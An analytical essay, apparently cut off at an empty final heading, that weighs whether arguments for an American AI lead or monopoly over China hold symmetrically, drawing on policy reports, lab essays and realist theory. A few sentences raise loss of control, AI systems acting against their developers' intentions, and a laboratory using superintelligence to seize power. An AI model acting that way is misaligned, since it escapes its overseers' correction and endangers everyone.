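# Do national-security arguments for concentrating AI power apply equally to the United States and China?

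## The argument for concentrating AI power and what symmetry means

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI, the most capable AI systems at a given time. Many American politicians, company heads and analysts believe that the two countries are in a race, that the winner may gain power no other state could counter, and that the United States must therefore concentrate its AI resources to win. Critics respond with the symmetry claim, that the reasons for fearing a Chinese monopoly on such power are equally reasons for fearing an American one. People who reject this make the asymmetry claim, that relevant differences between the two states make an American lead or monopoly much less dangerous than a Chinese one.

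A lead in AI is very different from a monopoly, but people often conflate the two in public debate. A state has a lead when its AI is more capable or more widely used than a rival's, but the rival can still resist and catch up. It has a monopoly when it controls advanced AI absolutely and no rival can match or resist it. Someone could consistently think that the United States is better governed than China, that an American lead would be good for the world, and that an American monopoly would be a disaster. Evidence that the United States is better governed does not settle whether its lead would be good or its monopoly disastrous.

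### The argument in steps

1. Advanced AI could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so great that its holder could impose its will on all rivals together.
2. It would be intolerable for China to hold that advantage.
3. So the United States must get it first.
4. So the United States should concentrate chips, talent, secrecy and legal authority at home, perhaps in a national project, a single government-run or government-directed effort to build the most advanced AI.

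The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" in 2014 for an advantage large enough to achieve "complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs how a state might gain one from the writings of people who hold this view. In their account, AI systems at some point do most of the work of improving AI. Progress then compounds, and whoever reaches that point first, even by a little, keeps pulling further ahead. The leader soon has superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and uses it to develop missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, drone swarms, and automated factories to produce them. It can then easily disarm its rivals, or threaten to, and permanently stop their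 AI programmes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, thought a lead of only months could be decisive.

Step 1 doesn't mention any country, and swapping the country names in the other three steps doesn't change how well each follows from the one before. An official in Beijing who believes step 1 and fears American supremacy would use the same reasoning to conclude that China should have a national project.

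The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 3. Even if China must not have the advantage, it doesn't follow that the United States must have it, unless someone is bound to get it. According to Mateusz, who analysed the argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, supporters usually fill the gap by saying that China will race regardless of what the United States does. This premise also works with the countries swapped, since Chinese officials can say the same about the United States.

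Mateusz splits the American case into four theses that its advocates tend to run together:

- AI capable of giving a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible in principle.
- It would be good, other things being equal, for the United States to be the first to get that advantage.
- The United States can build such AI soon enough to justify the investment.
- Trying to build it remains the best American bet even after rivals react.

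Only the second thesis concerns who deserves to win. The third may well be truer of the United States than of China, because the United States has more computing power, but a country's being closer to getting a weapon gives others no reason to want that country to have it.

Breaking the symmetry requires a premise that is true of only one of the two states and that bears on how dangerous its supremacy would be. A person with no stake in either country should be able to check the basis for that premise, such as whether courts and elections can restrain the government, or what the state did in the past when nobody could stop it. "Our values are better" is not enough by itself, because both governments can assert it with equal conviction. Even a sound premise may matter less than it seems, because the argument assumes that the winner can control the AI it builds. If people lose control, and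 AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that can no longer be corrected, the developers' nationality makes much less difference.

### The argument in American policy

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, made step 4 its top recommendation. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive domains and surpasses "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is close to what others call superintelligence. It proposed broad multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed giving the items they need a "DX Rating", a defence-procurement label that moves an order to the front of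 a supplier's queue. Neither measure would put the companies under government ownership. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. Axios (2025) interviewed two of them the following February and found a broad appetite in both parties for outcompeting China, at a time when neither Congress nor the new administration meant to regulate AI much.

President Trump gave the shortest version of the argument on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down so that safety work could catch up. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for this a day earlier. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, accepted the need for some guardrails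 but warned that losing the American edge "would be a national security threat".

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already named China getting ahead as America's biggest AI risk (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In a social media post quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he also wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard. Taken literally, this rules out France and Japan as well as China, so it does not depend on anything being wrong with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), which governs China.

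None of these officials made clear whether winning meant a lead or a monopoly. An "edge" sounds like a lead, but "whoever wins AI wins" suggests a contest that ends.

The United States currently leads China in AI. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind. The size of the gap has varied. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a measured performance gap that shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and in January 2026 a commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, described the Chinese laboratories as sometimes a bit closer and sometimes a bit further off.

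The American lead was far larger in computing power than in models when Segal compared the two countries in *The AI Balance of Power*. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips that train and run AI, and China had about 15 per cent. Those shares are now a year and a half old. It is harder to say which country leads in talent, since Segal notes that the United States attracts the most talented researchers while China trains close to half of the top tier. A fivefold advantage in computing power and a lead of months in models do not support the claim that American victory is assured, or the claim that the United States is about to be overtaken. The Lowy commentator, among others, doubts that the American advantage could become a monopoly at all.

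### National security and the good of the world

Xi Jinping could repeat Trump's sentence in Beijing, because any state can argue from its own security. Any government may give special weight to protecting its own people, and two governments can both be right that the other's supremacy would endanger them. On this reading the symmetry is complete, and it puts the two states in a security dilemma, where what one state does for its own defence looks threatening to the other and provokes a response. Mateusz gives the extreme case, in which Chinese leaders might strike first if they came to believe that the United States was about to acquire a decisive strategic advantage. They could do this without any ambition to rule others, if they held the belief in step 1 that American advocates have been urging on their own government.

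The other, impartial reading holds that the world as a whole would be better off if the United States won, and it offers reasons that someone outside both countries could accept. The Commission's report, for example, describes a party that is expanding surveillance and suppressing dissent, and a system so loyal to one man that it is "unlikely that anyone could dissuade Xi" from actions that risked a catastrophic war. Because this criticism is about missing restraints, anyone who makes it must also ask how well restraints would hold in Washington.

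People often move from the security reading to the impartial one without noticing. Mateusz observes that advocates of racing ask how American values can dominate the future while either assuming that those values are superior or not caring what would be good for other countries. The assumption of superiority needs evidence. Indifference to other countries is understandable as patriotism, but it gives those countries no reason to accept the dominance of American values.

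The answer also depends on whose standpoint one takes. Americans have courts, a vote and a constitution, and may reasonably fear Chinese supremacy more than their own government's, but they would still have to live under whatever their government became once it had that power. Chinese citizens are in a different position from the CCP. They may resent the party but fear foreign supremacy more, and want neither.

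Roughly four-fifths of humanity live in neither the United States nor China. For them, either country's monopoly would be a foreign one, and some of what they stand to lose is the same in both cases. Philosophers call it domination when a power could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. Someone who cares mainly about domination will therefore find the two monopolies more alike than someone who compares only how the two states would probably behave. The difference in probable behaviour remains, and it could be enormous for people who would have to live with it.

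Future generations have the most at stake in who controls AI, but no say in the decision. A particular risk to them is lock-in, in which AI makes a political arrangement permanent or very hard to reverse. Even if the United States is well governed in 2026, it may be badly governed in 2060, and the later government would inherit any AI monopoly the earlier one had won.

### Power inside the winning country

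The discussion so far has treated the United States and China as single actors. Neither country is one, and power can be concentrated within a country as well as between countries. Either kind of concentration can happen without the other. The United States could hold a large lead while several companies compete, Congress legislates and judges rule against the president. It could also lose its lead and end up with a handful of people controlling all the AI in the country.

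Private companies currently hold much of the American advantage in AI. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The leading laboratories also understand their systems better than the officials who would regulate them, and Segal thinks that a laboratory with superintelligence could itself launch cyberattacks or build new weapons to seize power. An American victory in the AI race might therefore put a single company in power.

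A national project would take that power from the companies or bind them to the state, leaving it in fewer hands. Step 4 would therefore concentrate power at home to prevent a concentration of power between states. Mateusz lists this among the dangers of racing because the American government and its allied AI developers could become a small ruling class and erode the democracy that the race was meant to protect. Amadori and colleagues likewise think it unclear whether a state that won would stay internally stable. Advocates can answer that American democracy survived the original Manhattan Project, which was also run by a strong executive. But a government that can use AI to replace soldiers, officials and police no longer needs their cooperation, and the atomic bomb could not replace them.

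The usual reason for trusting the United States more than China is that power in the United States is divided. If winning requires undoing that division, trying to win removes part of the difference between the two countries, which matters for the symmetry claim.

### How the race story reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's article traces them from there, drawing on a paper that its writer prepared with the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell. Companies immediately began citing these fears. According to the *New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned US intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions in public money so that OpenAI could match it. One official later concluded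 that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned at a Senate hearing on Facebook's handling of user data that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

Defence firms had a more direct interest. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to meet the Chinese threat and won large contracts in the same years, including a $249 million contract for Scale in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

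Official bodies gave the story authority. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report* opens with its executive director saying that Congress gave the commission the mission of maintaining the American advantage in AI. The 2021 report, from a commission chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged a fivefold rise in Pentagon AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. After ChatGPT was released the following month, some senior members of the administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever reached it first.

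This was a new and much stronger claim. Mateusz points out that for years "the AI race" might have meant only economic competition. Mateusz dates the rise of the stronger version to 2024 and mainly credits two essays, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. The Commission's Manhattan Project recommendation came out in November 2024.

Trump's officials still described AI as a race but reversed much of Biden's policy. Several doubted that AGI was close, and David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". This goal is about how widely American technology is used and doesn't involve gaining a decisive strategic advantage. It favours selling American chips abroad, whereas Biden's officials had wanted to withhold them from China.

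The story of an AI race with China has been most useful for opposing regulation in the United States. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says this use began in the mid-2010s. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Lawfare quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, as saying he would rather outrace China than saddle developers with European-style rules. It also quotes the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer as warning that a country that fell behind on AI would fall behind everywhere.

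Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the narrative of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Abiri, by contrast, finds officials and firms in both countries using the language of an AI arms race to resist regulation. The two findings are compatible because Ó hÉigeartaigh's concerns the race to superintelligence in particular, while Abiri's covers AI competition generally. A commercial interest behind a claim does not make it false, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. But the history does show that belief in a Chinese race to superintelligence spread in Washington with rather little evidence about China to support it. Mateusz reports one critic's complaint that the Commission's 2024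 report cited nothing to support its claims that the Chinese government intends to build AGI for decisive advantage.

### China's published plans

The Chinese government's main blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, it aims to spread AI applications across industry, most urgently to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but this cautious phrase does not commit anyone to a particular path. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which any serious state effort to build AGI by the American method would require.

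Some evidence does suggest that China is racing to build superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, though Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Commission reads Chinese industrial policy as a bid for global dominance in key sectors, including AI. Published plans also can't rule out a secret programme, because a government would not announce one in a document about industrial productivity. But a programme on the necessary scale would need chips that China is short of, and it would be hard to hide. Most likely, Chinese leaders want to be first in AI, as they do in batteries and aircraft, but have not organised the country around a race to superintelligence.

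If so, the premise that China will race regardless is weaker than its frequent repetition suggests. Chinese officials can point to the American AI Action Plan of 2025, whose opening line declares a race for "global dominance". Their intentions may change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, and Mateusz thinks an American Manhattan Project for AI could start the race that the Commission believed it was responding to.

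## The case for an American-led advantage

The best case for an American advantage rests on the claim that AI will soon change what any government can do to its own citizens and to other states, and that the CCP will use whatever AI it can get. On this view, a Chinese government that equipped its police and army with merely good AI would be dangerous even if nobody in Beijing had ever planned to build superintelligence. The argument assumes, as Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it". Supporters of the asymmetry claim think American society governs AI much better than the CCP does.

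### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, released in May 2026, is the fullest recent statement of this case. Anthropic expects transformative AI, a "country of geniuses in a data center", by 2028 and describes two worlds in which it might arrive.

In the long-lead scenario, Washington has tightened its export controls. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the gap is growing. Every frontier laboratory is American. When one of them releases a model with a big new capability in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use the interval to write the rules. Much of the world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies sell theirs only to a few autocracies. The lead attracts allies, the allies enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger market extends the lead. Washington also gains leverage to seek Beijing's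 cooperation on AI governance or trade.

In the near-parity scenario, Washington has left loopholes in the controls or loosened them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing compensates by deploying them faster in industry and the armed forces. Chinese military hackers have gained further access to critical infrastructure in most countries. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across much of the developing world, with second-tier but cheap models, and the CCP gains influence over the countries that depend on them.

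Chips make the difference between the United States and China. Laboratories with more computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms and increasingly use their own models to help build the next ones, so an advantage in chips compounds. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply 4 per cent as much computing power as those of Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. By its account, Chinese laboratories stay close anyway because they smuggle chips, rent them in data centres abroad and train models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic also cites a study estimating that the American advantage in computing power would be about eleven to one if Washington cut off Chinese access to American chips.

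Anthropic would gain from this policy, since Chinese laboratories compete with it, but it has also turned away business for the same cause. Chhabra (2025), the company's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that Anthropic refuses to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Outsiders can check the figures on chips, but the consequences of near-parity are a matter of judgement, and the company's interest is a reason to treat its judgement with more care.

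In the near-parity scenario, the United States still leads by some months, which is roughly its lead in December 2026. Anthropic is therefore comparing a long American lead with a short one, and neither scenario involves a Chinese monopoly. To justify extending that lead to two years, Anthropic has to show that near-parity is itself dangerous.

One argument for an American lead is that whoever gets a dangerous capability first can use it before others have prepared. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. With its help, the developers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had fixed the vulnerabilities.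 This is a good argument for being ahead, but not necessarily far ahead, since even a short lead leaves some months for repairs.

Anthropic's other argument is about safety. Laboratories in a close race feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to slow their own side down. A longer lead does help here, provided that the leader uses some of it to be more careful. Anthropic also thinks that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions than American ones.

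### How long a lead, and who would hold it

Aschenbrenner had made the safety argument two years earlier, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wanted the United States to have a lead of about two years, so that it could stop for six months if it needed more assurance that its AI systems were safe. With a lead of only two months, he thought, it would have to rush through the period when AI systems improve one another faster than people can follow.

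The same two years could also be enough to win a war. Aschenbrenner compares such a lead to the coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, when its weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and it destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, because AI would fit decades of military research into that time.

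In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a country with 100 million artificial geniuses could put ten million of them to work on military strategy, ten million on drone manufacture, ten million on weapons research, and so on. A rival three years behind, he suggests, might then resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves, but asks how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also count. The swordsmen comparison skips this step, because the Marines already have their rifles, whereas a country with better models still has to build the weapons they design.

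Amodei wants a coalition of democracies, rather than the United States alone, to hold such an advantage. Its members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, spread the economic benefits and defend one another. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies, admit other countries that met its standards, and make it "less and less attractive" to stay outside. Ideally the whole world would join.

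The entry requirement is relevant to the symmetry claim because admission depends on a government's conduct, so in principle China could meet the requirement and the United States could fail it. But Amodei leaves each member "full authority over its own affairs" and describes no way to discipline the member that supplies most of the AI.

Altman had already called for an American-led coalition in *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 opinion article for the *Washington Post*. He put the choice more bluntly, writing that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench themselves, with "no third option". A third option is that neither side gets far ahead, which is close to what has happened since he wrote. His proposals were milder. He wanted a continuing dialogue with China and raised the possibility of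 an international agency for AI like the one for atomic energy.

The argument from values treats near-parity between the United States and China as the main danger. Bill Drexel makes this argument in *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He expects the two countries to shape what the world accepts in automated warfare, state surveillance, human genetic engineering and the handling of catastrophic risks, and he sees little prospect that they will agree on any of it. He argues that two near-equal powers that cannot agree will undercut each other's standards, so the United States must pursue "decisive technical superiority". This reasoning shows only that one power should be well ahead. Drexel's case for the United States also depends on a judgement about the CCP, which he bases partly on its record of reproductive control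 and on genetic research in China that he calls grotesque.

Nobody in this group says how large a lead would be too large. Chhabra asked senators to keep "as large of a lead as possible" and spoke of extending American dominance. Even the slowdown that Amodei (2026) proposed in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* would leave the lead in place. Companies in democracies would coordinate first, and agreement with authoritarian governments would follow if possible. Amodei still asks Washington to withhold powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman responded favourably.

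Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times China's computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. If that is right, the United States can stay ahead without going as fast as it can.

### Why the winner's politics might matter

So far these are mostly reasons for wanting an advantage, and a Chinese strategist could borrow many of them. To show that the advantage would be safer in American hands, supporters rely on four mechanisms:

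- AI removes a ruler's need for human enforcers.
- Elections, courts and a free press can correct a government.
- Allies restrain a leading state that depends on them.
- The leading state's norms and technology spread to other countries.

Each of these supports the asymmetry claim only if it works differently in the two countries.

### Rule without human enforcers

Dictators have always needed other people to watch, arrest and shoot for them, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic thinks powerful AI may end this dependence, and treats surveillance in Xinjiang as an early example. Aschenbrenner imagines millions of police robots, AI systems that check every citizen for dissent, and an army that obeys one leader perfectly, which would make coups and rebellions impossible. A dictatorship with these tools might become permanent, which none has been before.

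Amodei acknowledges that this mechanism is not specific to China. He warns that a drone army could obey unlawful orders that trained people would be more likely to object to, and could let governments entrench their own power.

His remedies are mostly for the United States. He would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use and make any others accountable to courts and legislation, perhaps by giving judges an off switch. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action a right to AI as capable as the government's. In a January 2026 essay, he had raised the related worry that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. These proposals imply that American law does not already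 remove the danger.

A supporter of the asymmetry claim can answer that China is much closer to the danger. The CCP would only have to automate a system it already runs, while an American leader would first have to get past Congress, the courts and the next election. That is true and matters a great deal, but it makes the asymmetry depend on those checks. AI that replaces enforcers makes any bad government worse and longer-lasting, so the difference between the two countries has to come from the other three mechanisms.

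### Elections, courts and the press

Aschenbrenner gives the best account of this mechanism. He writes that he believes in democracy "because I don't know what the right values are", and that he would rather trust error correction, experimentation and competition. His argument requires only that Americans can reverse their government's mistakes more easily than Chinese citizens can, not that American values are better. An outsider can check this. American voters removed the party in the White House in 2020 and again in 2024. Chinese citizens have no such means of removing the CCP, and Chinese courts answer to it.

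Aschenbrenner also thinks that American institutions have already contained comparable power. In a later chapter, *The Project*, he points out that the American military could seize power today, and he attributes its restraint to laws, courts, norms and a shared commitment to liberal democracy that have lasted for hundreds of years. He would rather trust superintelligence to those institutions than to a company head, and he notes that the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested".

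Aschenbrenner's list of checks includes generals who refuse illegal orders, but the army of machines he describes elsewhere would have no such generals, so the technology would remove one of the safeguards he relies on. Secrecy could remove others, since the press cannot report a project it has not heard of and voters cannot punish anyone for it. He notes that Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials of an AI equivalent, which would help, though senators would still have to learn what those officials did afterwards.

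American institutions are also slow. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) favours a national project but concedes that "Traditional checks and balances weren't designed for this". It calls for something like the nuclear chain of command to prevent any one person or group from using the technology unchecked.

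Democratic accountability in the United States protects foreigners much less than it protects Americans. A Kenyan harmed by American AI policy cannot vote in American elections and must hope that enough Americans notice and care. But foreigners can argue their case openly in Washington, through the press, the courts and Congress, which they have much less chance of doing in Beijing.

### Allies the leader needs

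The United States cannot build frontier AI alone. Anthropic credits the American lead in chips partly to companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This leverage means allies can demand a say in how AI is used. Aschenbrenner wants a close alliance of democracies partly because it would provide "helpful checks and balances" on the use of superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' nuclear research and promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent.

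China has no comparable group of allies in its chip industry, and Chhabra argues that the CCP does not want one. He describes its "dual circulation" policy as an attempt to free China from foreign inputs while making other countries depend on Chinese outputs. If so, this is a real difference between the two states, but it is partly a product of American policy, since Washington and its allies have cut China off from the chips and machines it would otherwise depend on. The United States is also reducing its own dependence. Chhabra notes that factories in America now make some of the advanced chips that once came only from Taiwan.

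Allies restrain a leader only while it needs them. Congress cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946, once the bomb existed, and in 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent to the bomb's use. In Anthropic's long-lead scenario, the dependence is mutual because the allies need American models and the United States needs their chips and machines. If AI then enabled the United States to make the chips and machines itself, as Aschenbrenner's description of robot factories suggests it could, only the allies would still be dependent.

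Amodei's coalition could speed up this change. He intends the growing disadvantages of staying outside it to put pressure on autocracies, but they would also put pressure on the Netherlands if it disagreed with Washington over how to use AI.

### The spread of norms and technology

Altman says the contest is also about "exporting the values that the technology upholds". Chhabra told senators that the country with the most widely adopted AI infrastructure would help decide whether AI advances democratic or authoritarian values. The two countries do differ in what they export. Drexel (2026) points out in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* that Chinese regulations require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". Chinese "smart city" projects in poorer countries also come with surveillance systems. A journalist in a country choosing between the two suppliers has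 good reason to care which one it picks.

But Drexel denies that good values follow from a technical lead. American engineers built the internet on libertarian principles, and the CCP turned it into a tool for surveillance and censorship, with some help from American companies. He thinks American AI may now be eroding American values too, through deepfakes, targeted political manipulation and algorithms that amplify extreme content.

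His earlier report had conceded that the United States lacked a clear vision of how AI could strengthen democracy, and that American technology companies often accommodated authoritarian governments abroad. The remedies in CNAS's report included a presidential council on AI and a fund for democratic technology worth 15 per cent of China's estimated spending on authoritarian technology, neither of which depends on having the best model.

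The best model does not necessarily spread furthest. Drexel fears a world full of cheap, authoritarian AI that outsells slightly more sophisticated American products, which is close to what happens in Anthropic's near-parity scenario. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has long argued that how widely a country uses a technology matters more than who invents it. Norms and technology can therefore distinguish the two states, but how much depends on what American companies and officials choose to build and sell, and another year's lead at the frontier would add little to the difference by itself.

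### From a lead to a monopoly

Anthropic argues for a lead, but it dislikes the word "race" because that suggests a finish line, and it expects "an ongoing contest for advantage". Its stated aim is a "safe, near-term lead". Yet in its preferred scenario the lead reinforces itself and is still growing, and the company doesn't say when that growth should stop.

Amodei compared a three-year gap, one year longer than the upper end of that lead, to Marines facing swordsmen. Aschenbrenner thought that a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would mean "complete dominance". Whether two years amount to a lead or a monopoly thus depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly an army can use it, whatever the leading state intends.

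Drexel called for decisive superiority in 2025, but by June 2026 he doubted that either country would pull far ahead. He notes that Chinese laboratories trail by only months and that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years. If he is right, Anthropic's lead will not become a monopoly. But anyone who expects the much faster progress Aschenbrenner describes and still wants a two-year lead is in effect defending a monopoly, and needs arguments that support one.

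Some of the arguments for an American lead also support an American monopoly. A monopolist could take as long as it liked over safety, and others would be reluctant to attack it. American voters and judges might continue to correct their government, to the extent that it still needed their cooperation. The other two arguments are weak when applied to a monopoly. Allies cannot restrain a state that no longer needs them and that they cannot resist. The spread of American norms is attractive when countries adopt American technology by choice, but under a monopoly they would have no alternative.

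A monopoly would also undermine the deal that Aschenbrenner hopes will end the contest. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it promise to stay out of China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, in return for China accepting limits on its own AI. If the United States broke that promise, a China that was only behind could restart its programme, but a China facing a monopoly would have to rely on American goodwill. This would give China more reason to strike first, and Aschenbrenner himself expects every side to be strongly tempted to attack its rivals' data centres.

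The fear of automated repression weakens the case for an American lead, because the lead would do little about repression inside China. In the long-lead scenario, Chinese laboratories match the American models of 2028 a year or two later, so the lead would only delay the CCP's access to tools of repression. Aschenbrenner's promise of noninterference would leave the party free to use them.

Amodei's earlier writing was more hopeful. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes a plan in which democracies would offer autocracies the benefits of AI in exchange for nonaggression, and AI would then defeat censorship until Chinese citizens achieved democratic reforms themselves. This plan is hard to reconcile with the warning that AI could make popular rebellion impossible. Anyone who believes that warning and wants the United States to prevent automated repression in China must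 want it to have enough power to compel the CCP. That would require something much closer to a monopoly than the lead Anthropic asks for.

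## The case that any state's monopoly is dangerous

A state powerful enough to compel the CCP could also compel Japan, Brazil or Germany. Realists, who study how states behave with no authority above them, object to such power because nobody can be sure how its holder will use it later. Republican philosophers object because people at another's mercy are unfree even when they are treated well. Strategists add that a rival might go to war to stop a state from gaining such power. These objections apply even if the American and Chinese governments are not equally bad.

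### Power that others cannot balance

A state in danger has no police to call, so it must rely on its own strength and whatever allies it can find. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), argued that this makes "unbalanced power, whoever wields it," a "potential danger to others." Even if a dominant power behaves with moderation now, weaker states will worry about what it may do in future, because a friend may later become an enemy. Waltz did not claim that all powerful states behave alike. He noted that the American founders had warned against power without checks and balances at home, and asked whether such power was any less dangerous between countries.

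Elections let Americans correct their government, but they also make this worry worse in one respect. A Canadian official who trusts the current president knows little about the one who will take office in 2033.

Waltz also thought that a lack of opposition affects how a state behaves. While the Soviet Union threatened the United States, American policy was fairly constant, and allies could count on protection because protecting them served American security. Without that threat, he wrote, policy could become "capricious". His example was the war in Bosnia, where by his account the United States did not respond to the killing until Senator Robert Dole moved to make it an issue in the coming presidential election. This did not require bad intentions, because American leaders were free to act or not and could base the choice on domestic politics.

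States usually respond to unbalanced power by arming themselves or joining together, as they did against Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler. Waltz expected the same response to American dominance after the Cold War and listed China among the powers that might restore the balance, though he said theory could not predict when. This response, which realists normally expect, would not work against a monopoly on advanced AI.

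A lead leaves that remedy in place, and realists expect states to want a lead. *Reckless States and Realism* (2009), by John Mearsheimer, describes states as trying to be "somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals" because this gives them the best chance of survival. Waltz's warning still applies to a very large lead, because the American dominance that troubled him in 2000 was only a lead, since Russia and China had nuclear weapons.

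### Whether democracies are safer neighbours

The best reply to Waltz is that outsiders can infer something about a country's intentions from its form of government. According to the democratic peace thesis, which the political scientist Michael Doyle revived from Immanuel Kant in the 1980s, democracies rarely or never fight one another. The political scientist Jack Levy called this the closest thing to "an empirical law in the study of international relations". If the thesis is right, Germany and Japan have much less to fear from a powerful United States than from an equally powerful China, because of a difference in government that outsiders can check.

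Waltz accepted that democracies seldom fight one another but doubted that democracy was the cause. Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a post on the Nile, and he thought they held back because both were worried about Germany. The definition of democracy also tends to shift. Some American scholars had considered imperial Germany a model of the modern democratic state, but after August 1914 its enemies decided it had not been the right kind of democracy.

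The absence of war does not prove that a powerful democracy has left other countries alone. The United States undermined Salvador Allende, the elected president of Chile, without openly using force. Powerful states can often get their way peacefully where weaker ones would have to fight. A state with a monopoly on AI might never need to fight anyone, so even a century of peace would be little evidence that it had behaved well.

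Chinese leaders would have reason to fear American supremacy even if they fully accepted the democratic peace thesis. Doyle observed that democracies fight at least their share of wars against other kinds of state, and Waltz added that citizens of democracies tend to regard undemocratic countries as bad whatever those countries do.

For other democracies, the thesis is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one. It is a much weaker reason to accept an American monopoly, because it applies to the United States only as long as the country remains a democracy. If American democracy failed, Germany and Japan could still rearm or look for other allies if the United States had only a lead, but not if it had a monopoly.

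### Living at another's mercy

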